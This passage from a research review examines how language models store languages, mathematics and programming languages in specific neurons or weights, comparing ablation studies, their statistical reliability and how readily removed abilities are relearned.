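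If the researchers had left Japanese out of the comparison, DLN would probably have labelled most of those 232 neurons as Chinese only. Switching them off would then have seemed to remove Chinese without harming the other languages.

Other models have a similar structure. Chinese shares 88 percent of its neurons with other languages in SmolLM3-3B and 83 percent in Qwen3-4B. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, intervening on only the neurons exclusive to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 0.25 nats. Intervening on the shared neurons as well raised it by 2.36 nats, and most of the extra harm to other languages was to Japanese.

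French and Spanish overlap less. In Llama-3.1-8B, French shares only 20 percent of its DLN neurons with any other language, and Spanish 26 percent. Averaging the gate values of the French-only neurons still raised the loss on French by 1.21 nats. This suggests that Tang and colleagues could have avoided some of the damage to Spanish by choosing neurons more strictly, although they used a different model.

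A unit smaller than a neuron might separate Chinese from Japanese better. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's internal values from a few active "features" out of a much larger set. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to languages. If a neuron that serves both languages combines a Chinese feature with a Japanese one, an experimenter could remove only the Chinese feature. But if the model uses the same feature for both, the trade-off between removing Chinese and preserving Japanese remains.

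### English as a special case

English is hard to switch off, and LAPE finds very few neurons for it. Tang and colleagues suggested that a model needs fewer neurons specific to its dominant language, while the DLN results suggest that LAPE misses English neurons with negative gate values. Neither idea explains why setting these neurons to zero in Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the loss on English, whichever method chose them. If English depended on a few special neurons, zeroing them should seriously damage the model's English.

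A third explanation is that the model uses most of its English neurons for other languages too, so methods that look for differences between languages would miss them. Tang and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They shifted each language's hidden states so that their average matched that of one target language, then compared the hidden states of translated texts. In LLaMA-2 70B, the translations matched best when the target was English, which suggests that the model organizes other languages around English. In the largest BLOOM model, whose training text was more balanced, several languages were central in this way, including English and Chinese.

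Damage experiments also offer some support. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in all three models, switching off more neurons damaged English more gradually than Spanish, Chinese or code. They take this to mean that English ability is distributed throughout the network. Zeroing the English neurons that CRANE selected also lowered the Chinese and Vietnamese exam scores, so those neurons were important to other languages too. In Qwen3-4B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, nearly two thirds of the neurons that DLN linked to English were also linked to other languages, most often Chinese.

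Still, part of English seems to be separable. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 percent of the neurons for English, far more than LAPE finds, and the harm to the other domains stayed close to the random control. Not every model has a shortage of English neurons. In BLOOM, Zeng and colleagues found about 15,900 for English and 14,000 for French, though they used a different selection method.

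Performance in English can also drop when researchers target another language. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on English exam questions fell from 42.5 to 39.3 percent after they removed the Arabic weights, and to 39.7 percent after they removed the Vietnamese ones. They don't report what removing randomly chosen weights does to this test, so the drop may come from general damage to the model.

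### The core linguistic region

To find what all languages have in common, Zhang and colleagues summed each weight's importance over their six languages and took the highest-scoring weights in each weight matrix. They call this small set the core linguistic region. They then removed the top 3 percent of weights from LLaMA-2 7B and tested it on 30 languages, 24 of which they had not used to select the weights.

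The model lost all 30 languages. English had the lowest final perplexity, but it still rose from 7.7 to 16,573. Tamil rose from 4.2 to 381,071. Removing the same number of random weights raised perplexity only to 8.4 on English and 5.0 on Tamil, and removing the lowest-scoring weights had almost no effect.

Guessing evenly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, and the damaged model did worse than this in 26 of the 30 languages. Above 32,000, a higher perplexity means the model is more confident in wrong predictions, not that it has lost more of the language. This may explain why removing the top 1 percent of weights gave a perplexity of 67.6 million on Arabic, while removing the top 3 percent gave about 127,000.

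Part of the collapse comes from a few outlier dimensions, which are positions in the hidden state that affect the model far more than the others. Two of LLaMA-2 13B's 5,120 positions, 2100 and 4743, are outliers. Before each attention step, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies every position by a learned weight. Zhang and colleagues reset the first layer's weight for position 2100 to 1, its value before training. This raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.9 to 83,224. The same change at position 2800 or 4200 had no noticeable effect. Multiplying the weight for position 2100 by 4 made the model complete "Fudan University is located in" with nonsense syllables instead of "Shanghai".

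A single weight can't store 30 languages, so changing it probably causes the collapse by distorting the hidden state so badly that later layers can't use what they have learned. The collapse therefore shows that the model needs the core weights, but not that they store its knowledge of the languages.

The outliers are only part of the explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues also removed whole rows or columns from the attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-2 13B, starting with those that contained the most core weights. Removing the top one from each matrix raised perplexity from 5.9 to 5,218, but it rose only to 11 when they left the two outlier dimensions alone. Removing the top ten from each matrix pushed perplexity past 500,000 even when they left the outliers alone, while removing ten random ones raised it only to about 7.

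The word "linguistic" may also be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested the damaged model only on text in human languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could still handle code or arithmetic. The model can recover with further training, but until then it is of little use for any task that involves text.

A set of neurons chosen for one language can include some that the model needs for every language. The Arabic neurons that Zeng and colleagues found in BLOOM may be an example. Switching them off raised perplexity by 309 percent on Arabic, but also by 109 percent on Hindi and by at least 47 percent on each of the other seven languages. Perplexity on English rose more when the Arabic neurons were switched off (55 percent) than when the English neurons were (22 percent). The size of the Arabic set doesn't explain this, because switching off almost as many Vietnamese neurons raised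 perplexity on the other languages by only 14 to 18 percent.

The selection rule could be responsible. It measures a neuron's lead in one language in standard deviations, so a small lead is enough to select the neuron if its other scores are nearly equal. Suppose a neuron scores 12 for Arabic and 10 for each of the other eight languages. Its average is 10.2 and its standard deviation is only 0.63, so its Arabic score is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. That passes the cutoff of 2, even though the neuron is almost as active in every other language. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the neurons that are most active overall, and Zhang and colleagues by removing neurons that are also on other languages' lists.

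### Comparing the damage with brain recordings

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to compare shared and language-specific weights. The scans came from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. The researchers gave the text to six models and fitted a linear formula to predict activity at each point in the brain from each model's final hidden states. They then measured how well the predictions correlated with recordings they had held back.

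They chose weights with the same kind of importance estimate as Zhang and colleagues. Zeroing the top 1 percent of the weights shared by all three languages reduced the average correlation by 60 percent. It also brought the hidden states for the three languages much closer together, whereas zeroing one language's weights left them in separate groups.

Zeroing one language's weights had a smaller effect on the brain predictions, mainly those for native speakers of that language. But removing the English or French weights affected the predictions for both English and French speakers more than those for Chinese speakers, which fits other evidence that similar languages share more of the model. Cui and colleagues used only three languages and one story, so they can't tell whether shared vocabulary, script or grammar is responsible.

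The 60 percent drop is harder to interpret because the model had broken down. Zeroing the shared weights in Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker brain predictions could simply reflect this general breakdown, and they suggest comparing different removals that damage text prediction equally. The damaged models still kept about 40 percent of the original correlation on average. Even a model that can no longer predict text may encode the word it has just read in its hidden states, which could be enough to predict some brain activity.

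## Is reasoning separate from the language that was removed?

A model that loses French might keep its ability to reason or lose some of it too. A separate question is whether researchers can remove reasoning itself by finding the neurons behind it and switching them off. The evidence on both questions comes mostly from school mathematics. GSM8K is a set of English word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and MGSM is 250 of those problems translated into other languages. Each answer is a number, so it's the same in every language and easy to check.

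### Mathematics after a language is switched off

Zhao and colleagues ran MGSM on Vicuna and Mistral, dividing the layers into early, middle and last as in their reading test. For each of German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, they switched off the language's neurons in some parts of the model, then tested the model in both that language and English. The neurons they switched off again included rows and columns of the attention matrices. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the five languages.

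| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, target language | Vicuna, English | Mistral, target language | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 20.4 | 26.3 | 46.0 |
| Language neurons, all but middle-layer attention | 7.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 46.2 |
| Language neurons, early and last layers | 8.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 44.0 |
| Language neurons, middle layers | 3.4 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| Random neurons, middle layers | 12.2 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
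| Random neurons, all layers | 12.5 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 45.2 |

When the researchers spared only the attention neurons in the middle layers, Mistral's score in the target language fell by 8 points, but its English score stayed at 46.2 percent. Whatever Mistral uses to solve problems in English therefore survived. The result doesn't show whether it could still reason about problems in the target language, because trouble reading the problem or writing out the working would also lower the score. The fall ranged from 3.6 points in Spanish to 12.8 in Chinese.

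Switching off a language's neurons in the middle layers lowered the English score too. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers do the reasoning for every language, in English. Vicuna's results support the idea of shared layers, because its English score fell by 13.2 points, compared with 2.0 when random neurons in the same layers were switched off. Mistral's results give it little support, because its English score fell by 7.8 points, compared with 6.8 for random neurons in the middle layers.

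X-CSQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions in several languages, gives clearer evidence. Switching off only the attention neurons in the middle layers lowered English accuracy by 24 points in Vicuna and 10 in Mistral. Switching off random neurons or the language's feed-forward neurons in the same layers lowered it by less than 2 points in either model. The shared part of the work therefore seems to depend on attention, which combines facts from different parts of a question.

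An attention neuron on the Spanish list may matter for English because the model needs it for any text. The selection method doesn't filter out such neurons. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by sparing every neuron that was also on the English list, and Mistral's loss in the target languages shrank from 8.0 to 6.1 points. However, they ran this check only with the middle-layer attention neurons left on, a setting in which English had not suffered. The harm to English could therefore mean that the model uses the same computation for Spanish and English problems, or just that the Spanish list contains some general-purpose neurons.

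Some of the outputs that Tezuka and Inoue collected point more directly to a shared computation. With the outward neurons for a language switched off, a few answers still fitted the question but came out in a different language. For example, an Italian question got an answer in English, and a Japanese question got one in Chinese. Apparently, the model still computed the content of the answer in those cases, and only the output language changed.

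*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that Korean neurons in the early layers are notably less active on mathematics problems than on general tasks. This fits the idea that reasoning is separate from language, but it could also be because mathematics problems contain many digits and symbols that aren't Korean.

### GSM8K and its sampling error

Armstrong and colleagues tested the same three chat models as before on GSM8K, switching off 2 percent of the neurons each time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the difference from the random control in brackets.

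| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |

The researchers used only 150 problems, so chance alone can move these scores by several points. If a model solves a fraction $p_1$ of $n$ problems in one condition and $p_2$ in another, the standard error of the difference is

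$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $n = 150$ and both scores near one third, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors, or about 11 points, only about one time in twenty.

The code neurons' effect is well beyond that in every model, at 3.4 standard errors in Qwen, 5.8 in Llama and 3.2 in Mistral. In Llama, the effect of the English neurons is 2.8 standard errors, and that of the Chinese neurons only just reaches 2.0 (the standard error is a little smaller for Chinese because the score is lower). The other seven differences are below 1. With twelve comparisons, there's roughly a two in five chance that at least one reaches 2.0 by luck, so the 10 points for Chinese could easily be noise.

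This calculation assumes that each condition used different problems. They all used the same ones, so the true error may be smaller, but working it out would require the results for each problem. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out variation from the choice of random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues drew only one random set per model, and switching it off raised Qwen's score by 5 points and lowered Llama's by 8. With another draw, the result for Spanish in Llama might not have been exactly zero.

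Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese results to how much Chinese mathematics each model probably saw in training. They presume that Llama saw the most, then Qwen, then Mistral. That order is hard to believe, because Qwen comes from a Chinese company and seems the most likely of the three to have trained on Chinese mathematics, yet it lost only 1.3 points. The 10.7-point gap between Llama and Mistral is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so there may be no pattern to explain.

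MGSM has the same problem, with 250 questions per language. Mistral's 7.8-point fall in English is about 1.8 standard errors. Using fixed questions can also mislead. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) turned the MGSM questions into templates with new names and digits, and added irrelevant details to some of them. Every model tested did markedly worse, especially in languages with little training text. Small differences on the original questions are therefore weak evidence of differences in general mathematical ability.

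MMLU, an English exam with about 14,000 questions, is a larger test. LLaMA-2 7B lost about 3 points on it when Zhang and colleagues removed the model's Arabic or Vietnamese weights. With that many questions, the standard error of these differences is only about 0.6 points, so the drops are real. The model lost 16 to 18 percent of its margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The two removals lowered the score by nearly the same amount, as one would expect from general damage. The exam also tests knowledge as much as reasoning.

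These results support the first claim reasonably well for English, since removing Spanish, Chinese, Arabic or Vietnamese leaves most of a model's English problem-solving in place. It is much less clear what happens to reasoning in the removed language, because a model that can't read a question can't answer it even if it can still do the reasoning.

### Hiding the language from the middle layers

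Suppressing language-specific information can even improve reasoning slightly. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, worked with directions in the hidden state instead of neurons. They gave a model problems in 11 languages and averaged the hidden state at the last token of each problem, separately for each language and layer. They then split these averages into a part common to all languages and a small number of directions along which the languages differ. If $s_1, \dots, s_r$ are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the intervention changes a hidden state $h$ to

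$$h' = h - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{r} (h \cdot s_k)\, s_k$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the removal. If a hidden state extends 3 units along one of the directions, $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves 1.5 units and $\lambda = 1$ leaves none. With 11 languages, there can be only about ten such directions, out of thousands of dimensions. In the main experiments, the researchers removed the language component in the middle layers and put it back in higher ones.

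The average MGSM score rose in all ten models tested, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with a mean gain of 1.7. Most of these gains are too small to trust individually. Even the same unmodified three-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 56.4 in one of the paper's tables and 55.8 in another. Still, it would be unlikely for all ten scores to rise if the intervention did nothing. The models also improved on questions about common sense and general knowledge.

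In the main experiments, where the researchers restored the language component later on, the models used the language of the question about as often as before, and sometimes more often. This counts against one possible explanation, that the models switched to English, their best language. At higher removal strengths, however, they did tend to answer in English whatever the language of the question. Removing the component from the upper layers harmed both the answers and the choice of language, which agrees with the finding that most language neurons are in the later layers.

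However, in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention shifted the hidden states for French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili towards the English ones, which hardly moved. Even the Chinese hidden states shifted towards English, though Qwen was trained heavily on both languages. The experiment may therefore show that these models reason best when their internal representation of a problem resembles the English one, rather than that they reason without any language.

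The models could still read the Thai problem and usually answered it as before. For a few layers, they lost most of the information about which language the problem was in. This is good evidence that the middle layers don't need that information to solve the problem, but weak evidence about a model that can no longer read Thai.

### Cutting out mathematics

The best evidence for the second claim in the GSM8K table comes from switching off the code neurons. This lowered all three models' scores by 16 to 24 points more than the random control did, even though the problems contain no code. Switching off the English neurons barely lowered the scores of two of the models, even though the problems are in English. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons.

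The altered models may have lost something narrower than reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues found the code neurons by running the models on short Python programs, which are full of digits, brackets, equals signs and line breaks. Worked answers to GSM8K problems contain many of these too. A model that often writes the wrong digit will fail a problem even if it chooses the right numbers to multiply. The researchers also stopped each answer after 256 tokens, so a model whose answers became longer would lose points for that alone. Comparing the altered models' plans with their arithmetic would help distinguish these possibilities.

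Other researchers have tried to remove mathematics directly. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, score individual weights instead of neurons. A weight's score is its absolute size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives, added up over a set of texts:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{k} \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j^{k} \rVert_2$ is the strength of its input across the tokens of text $k$. A weight of 0.02 with an input strength of 50 gets the same score as a weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 2. The researchers make one list of the top-scoring weights on mathematics problems and another for reading or general exam questions. They keep the weights that are only on the mathematics list.

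Setting those weights to zero nearly eliminated mathematical ability in five models of one to eight billion parameters. Scores on reading and general knowledge fell about as much as when the researchers zeroed the same number of random weights. When they skipped the subtraction, zeroing the weights ruined the other abilities as well. LAPE gave inconsistent results when Christ and colleagues used it to look for mathematics neurons.

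Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, repeated this in four languages with machine-translated problems. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with both lists limited to the top 1 percent of weights. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Language | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | RACE, before | RACE, after |
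|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.5 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| German | 58.5 | 1.7 | 39.6 | 38.0 |
| French | 58.0 | 1.2 | 41.3 | 38.2 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 1.7 | 38.8 | 36.2 |

RACE and GSM8K don't give a fair comparison, so these results are weak evidence that the model lost mathematics but kept the language, the reverse of the language experiments. RACE has four options, so the model started only 14 to 20 points above guessing, and it lost between a tenth and a fifth of that margin. More importantly, RACE only requires the model to pick an option, whereas GSM8K requires a long chain of correct tokens. If an answer takes 100 tokens, lowering each token's chance of being acceptable from 99.7 to 97 percent cuts the share of correct answers from 74 to 5 percent. A modest loss of fluency could therefore wipe out the GSM8K score and barely affect RACE. A better control would be a task that also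 requires a long, exact answer but no mathematics, such as copying out a list in a new order.

Results from amplifying the weights instead of switching them off suggest that they matter most for calculation. When Shomali and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, some wrong answers became right, mainly because the model corrected arithmetic errors while its line of reasoning stayed much the same. Formatting can also affect scores. Zeroing about 16,000 weights in Qwen3-4B raised its English score by 19 percent under strict marking, but by only 5 percent when the marking program accepted a number in any format.

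The loss doesn't seem to come from any small group of weights. When Shomali and colleagues zeroed random portions of the mathematics weights, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how many they zeroed. In the core linguistic region, by contrast, resetting one weight caused a collapse.

The mathematics weights for different languages partly overlap, most of all in the middle layers. This is consistent with the idea that languages share the middle layers, although overlap doesn't show what the weights do. A more direct test would be to remove the weights found with English problems and then give the model problems in Hindi. If the model uses the same weights for mathematics in both languages, its Hindi score should collapse too.

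### School subjects

Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons tied to four broad areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They used the same measure as for languages, so a neuron with no preference again has a share of 0.25. Mathematics is unusual among school subjects because it has its own symbols.

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject, and 99 percent were below 0.39. About 1 percent of neurons exceeded 0.60 for languages and code. The small number of exam questions doesn't explain the lack of high subject shares, because a small sample would tend to produce more extreme shares by chance.

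Yet the models do represent the subject of a question. A simple classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, identified the subject more than 85 percent of the time. It can do this because many weak preferences add up to a strong signal. Suppose 1,000 independent activations are each a tenth of a standard deviation higher on biology questions than on physics questions. Any one of them barely separates the subjects, but their sum differs by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2 standard deviations, which is enough to tell the subjects apart nearly every time. In that case the classifier works well, but there is no small set of biology neurons to switch off.

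Switching off a subject's neurons damages that subject more than others, but the damage is much less selective than it is for languages. After subtracting the random control, accuracy fell on average by 12 to 18 points in the targeted subject and by 3 to 8 points in the others. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage "flat", meaning about the same in every subject, which overstates how evenly it is spread.

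Some of the contrast also comes from using different measures. The researchers measured languages by loss, which can rise by many nats, and subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can't fall much below guessing. A model that starts at 60 percent can lose only about 35 points, which limits how far the damage to the targeted subject can exceed the damage to the rest. Measuring loss on biology and history textbooks would allow a fairer comparison with languages. This matters because biomedicine is the area closest to the knowledge that developers might want to remove.

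### Programming languages

Programming languages fall between human languages and school subjects. They have different grammars but share many words and symbols, and a program can often do the same job in any of them. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) looked for neurons specific to C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript.

They first tried LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B, but switching off the Python neurons it identified lowered the share of Python tasks solved only from 46 to 43 percent, while lowering JavaScript from 41 to 26 percent. So they instead scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. The next table shows the effect of switching off these neurons, measured as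 the percentage of programming tasks for which at least one of three attempts passed all the tests.

| Language | Neurons in its set | Untouched model | Random neurons off | Own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 31.1 | 6.7 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 27.4 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 4.3 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 23.2 |

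For every language, removing its own neurons lowered its score much more than removing random ones did. The effect was most striking for Go, where removing 315 neurons (0.02 percent of the model) eliminated most of the model's ability in the language but left its Java, Python and JavaScript scores about the same. The random results are erratic, though. Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the C++ score by 16 points, while removing twice as many lowered the Python score by only 9.

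Some of the damage spread to other programming languages. Switching off the C++ neurons lowered the Java score from 49 to 32 percent, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 42. Switching off the Java neurons hardly affected C++. The Python neurons were almost as important for JavaScript as for Python, and without them the JavaScript score fell from 41 to 9 percent. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model trained on code, switching off the Python neurons made almost no difference to JavaScript.

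Yin and colleagues also found a set of about 12,000 neurons, 0.9 percent of the Llama model, that score highly in all five languages. Without them the model solved no tasks in any language. This resembles the core linguistic region, but writing working programs, like writing out a mathematics solution, is fragile, and removing the same number of random neurons left scores of only 8 to 21 percent.

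### Does separation come from the training data?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to the text that models learn from. Chinese, Spanish and code use largely different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly changes the weights that handle Chinese tokens. Over billions of tokens, some neurons come to specialize in Chinese. Biology and physics questions use mostly the same English words, so training on either changes much the same weights. On this account, a skill becomes separable only if its training text has tokens of its own.

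Their experiments are consistent with this but didn't vary the training data. They compared finished models, in which languages differ from school subjects in many ways at once. A language has its own grammar and tokens, and usually far more training text than a school subject.

The form of the tests may matter as much. In the language tests, the model has to predict Chinese characters or Spanish words, and the Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers, where they can affect the choice of token most directly. In the subject tests, the right answer is always a letter such as B or C, so questions about anatomy and history require the same tokens. Separate neurons may therefore form wherever a model has to produce different tokens. If so, reading and reasoning should stay shared even between languages that have no tokens in common, which an account based on training text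 as a whole does not predict.

The method of finding neurons may also explain the null result. LAPE didn't reliably separate programming languages or mathematics, but methods that take gradients or weights into account did. Armstrong and colleagues chose their neurons by activity alone, and they acknowledge that other methods might find different ones. A neuron that is equally active on all subjects could still matter mostly for biology, and counting neurons with a share above 0.60 can't rule that out.

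Programming languages are a useful test of the explanation because their tokens overlap so much. If skills could be separated only when their tokens were largely distinct, it should be hard to remove Go without harming Java, yet switching off 315 neurons removed most of Go and left Java unharmed. The results still allow a weaker version of the explanation, in which skills separate more easily the less their tokens overlap. Removing C++ damaged Java, which fits that version. Removing Python fits it less well, because it severely damaged JavaScript in one model and barely affected it in the other, although the two languages look the same in both.

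Researchers could settle whether languages separate so well because they use different tokens by training two small models on the same English text. One model would have a second copy of the vocabulary for biology, so that "cell" in a biology text and "cell" in a story about a prison become different tokens. If neurons selective for biology formed only in that model, distinct tokens would be the cause. If they formed in neither, the separation between languages would have to come from grammar, the amount of text or some other feature of languages.

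## How easily does the language come back?

How easily a language returns depends on how the experimenter switched off its neurons. If the neurons were only masked, lifting the mask restores the language. An experimenter who overwrote weights with zeros has to retrain the model, and the result depends on whether training is allowed to change those weights.

### Lifting a mask

Most of the experiments described so far, including those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Le and Li, used masks, so the model has nothing to relearn. Anyone who has the model's file can restore the language by removing the mask.

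Training a masked model doesn't erase the masked neurons either. While a mask holds a neuron at zero, the neuron's weights don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them unchanged, apart from any general shrinking of weights that the training method applies. Lifting the mask makes the neurons useful again if the rest of the network hasn't changed too much.

Even a change to the weights can be reversed without retraining. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts about invented authors. They then recovered 50 percent of that knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 percent in Google's Gemma just by shifting the hidden states.

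### Which zeroed weights can grow back

Zeroed weights don't always recover when training is allowed to change them. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state that a feed-forward neuron adds to, the gradients for its output weights $d_j$ and its two lists of input weights, $u_j$ and $g_j$, on a single token are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{for } d_j &: \quad \mathrm{act}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j)\,\delta \\
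\text{for } u_j &: \quad \mathrm{act}(x \cdot g_j)\,(d_j \cdot \delta)\,x \\
\text{for } g_j &: \quad \mathrm{act}'(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j)\,(d_j \cdot \delta)\,x
\end{aligned}$$

If an experimenter zeroes only the output weights $d_j$ of a French neuron, the gradient with respect to $d_j$ is still nonzero, so these weights can start to grow again. The neuron's other two lists of weights are intact, so it still responds to French as before, and the model only has to relearn what the neuron should add.

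If the experimenter zeroes all three lists, the neuron's gradients are all zero, because SiLU gives 0 for an input of 0. The neuron's output then stays at zero however long the training lasts. Zeroing any two of the lists has the same effect. An experiment that zeroes whole neurons and lets their weights change therefore tests whether the rest of the model can relearn the language without them.

### Removing and retraining the shared core

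Zhang and colleagues tested retraining with the zeroed weights kept at zero and with them free to change. However, they had removed the core linguistic region, which every tested language needs, rather than the neurons of a single language.

The researchers zeroed the 1 percent of weights in LLaMA-2 7B with the highest importance scores, then trained the model only on Chinese text from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. In one version the zeroed weights could change during training, and in another they stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers zeroed and froze the 1 percent with the lowest scores. They then measured perplexity on Chinese text from WeChat and English text from a web collection called Falcon.

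| Chinese samples | Chinese, core free | Chinese, core frozen | Chinese, control | English, core free | English, core frozen | English, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 6.452 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 6.050 | 674 | 6.052 | 14.4 | 158,431 | 14.5 |
| 5,000 | 6.058 | 292 | 6.053 | 15.4 | 343,498 | 15.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.303 | 117 | 6.305 | 15.9 | 175,567 | 15.9 |
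| 20,000 | 6.559 | 20.7 | 6.556 | 19.0 | 32,506 | 18.7 |
| 50,000 | 6.175 | 9.13 | 6.180 | 31.6 | 12,455 | 29.0 |
| 200,000 | 5.604 | 6.25 | 5.581 | 449 | 5,302 | 488 |

When the core was free to change, training on 2,000 samples lowered Chinese perplexity from over 250 million to 6.05. English also recovered, to a perplexity of 14.4, even though all the samples were Chinese.

With the core frozen, Chinese took about 200,000 samples to get close to normal, a hundred times as many, and it still trailed the control. English never recovered. Its final perplexity of 5,302 is better than guessing evenly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, but a model based only on how often each English token occurs would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had to relearn the basic rules of language in its other weights, and that rules learned from Chinese alone didn't suit English.

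The fast early progress with the frozen core is less impressive than it looks. The first 2,000 samples lowered the loss on Chinese by 12.8 nats, but 9.0 of those only brought the model back to the loss it would have if it gave every token equal probability. A model can get that far by becoming less confident in its wrong predictions.

With a free core, the model recovers almost too well. Its Chinese perplexity stays within half a percent of the control's at every stage, as if it had never lost its core. In a related experiment on Arabic, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 256 samples and a learning rate of at most 0.00005. At that batch size, 2,000 samples would give only about eight updates. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so a zeroed weight could grow to about 0.0004, while typical weights in such a model are around 0.02.

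A software fault could explain this. Training programs often keep a second, more precise copy of the weights and overwrite the working copy with it after each update. If the zeros were only in the working copy, the first update would have restored the original core. This is a guess, but comparing the regrown weights with the original ones would show whether it is right. The frozen-core results don't have this problem, because perplexity stayed far too high for the original weights to have returned.

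### Why English gets worse again

In the model with the free core, English perplexity rises from 14.4 after 2,000 Chinese samples to 449 after 200,000. English gets just as bad in the control, which never lost its core, so the cause is the long training on Chinese alone, not the removal. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. An update that helps Chinese slightly but harms English badly still lowers the training loss, and the training data has no English text to correct the damage.

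Changes to the core seem to be partly responsible. In the Arabic experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an undamaged LLaMA-2 7B on 100,000 Arabic sentences, either updating all the weights or freezing the 5 percent with the highest importance scores. At the higher of two learning rates, freezing those weights reduced the final perplexity on Chinese from 563 to 91 and on English from 20.6 to 18.8, while perplexity on Arabic was about 3.56 either way. At a tenth of that rate, freezing made little difference. Freezing a random 5 percent would be a useful comparison, because freezing any weights limits how much a model can change.

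### What this means for a single language

The experiment doesn't show that a model would relearn French from 2,000 samples after losing its French neurons. There are reasons to expect either faster or slower recovery than with the core.

Recovery could be faster than after removing the core, because the damage is much smaller. Removing the core raised the loss on Chinese by 17.5 nats compared with the control, while removing only the weights specific to Chinese raised it by 0.34. The model would also keep its other languages, along with any grammar and knowledge they share with the missing one. If the French neurons had to stay at zero, the model could probably relearn French in its other neurons with far fewer than 200,000 samples, because it would still have its basic ability to process text.

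Recovery could be slower after removing French neurons than after removing the core, because removing the core leaves most of the weights specific to each language in place. That may be why English returned without training on any English text. Once the core worked again, the model could use the English weights it still had. Removing French neurons would take out the weights specific to French. Training on Chinese would do little to rebuild them, so the model would probably need French text.

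Zhang and colleagues also removed the weights for single languages, but they didn't retrain those models. No published study seems to have switched off one language's neurons and then tracked how the model relearns the language. Lee and colleagues measured how small models relearned Korean, but they had suppressed the language through further training instead of removing neurons. The remaining evidence comes from models that lost something other than a language.

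### When other neurons take over

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed units that respond to place names. They trained three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find and label names in text. In each model, they ranked the units by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, set the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task. The units appear to be positions in the hidden state, not feed-forward neurons.

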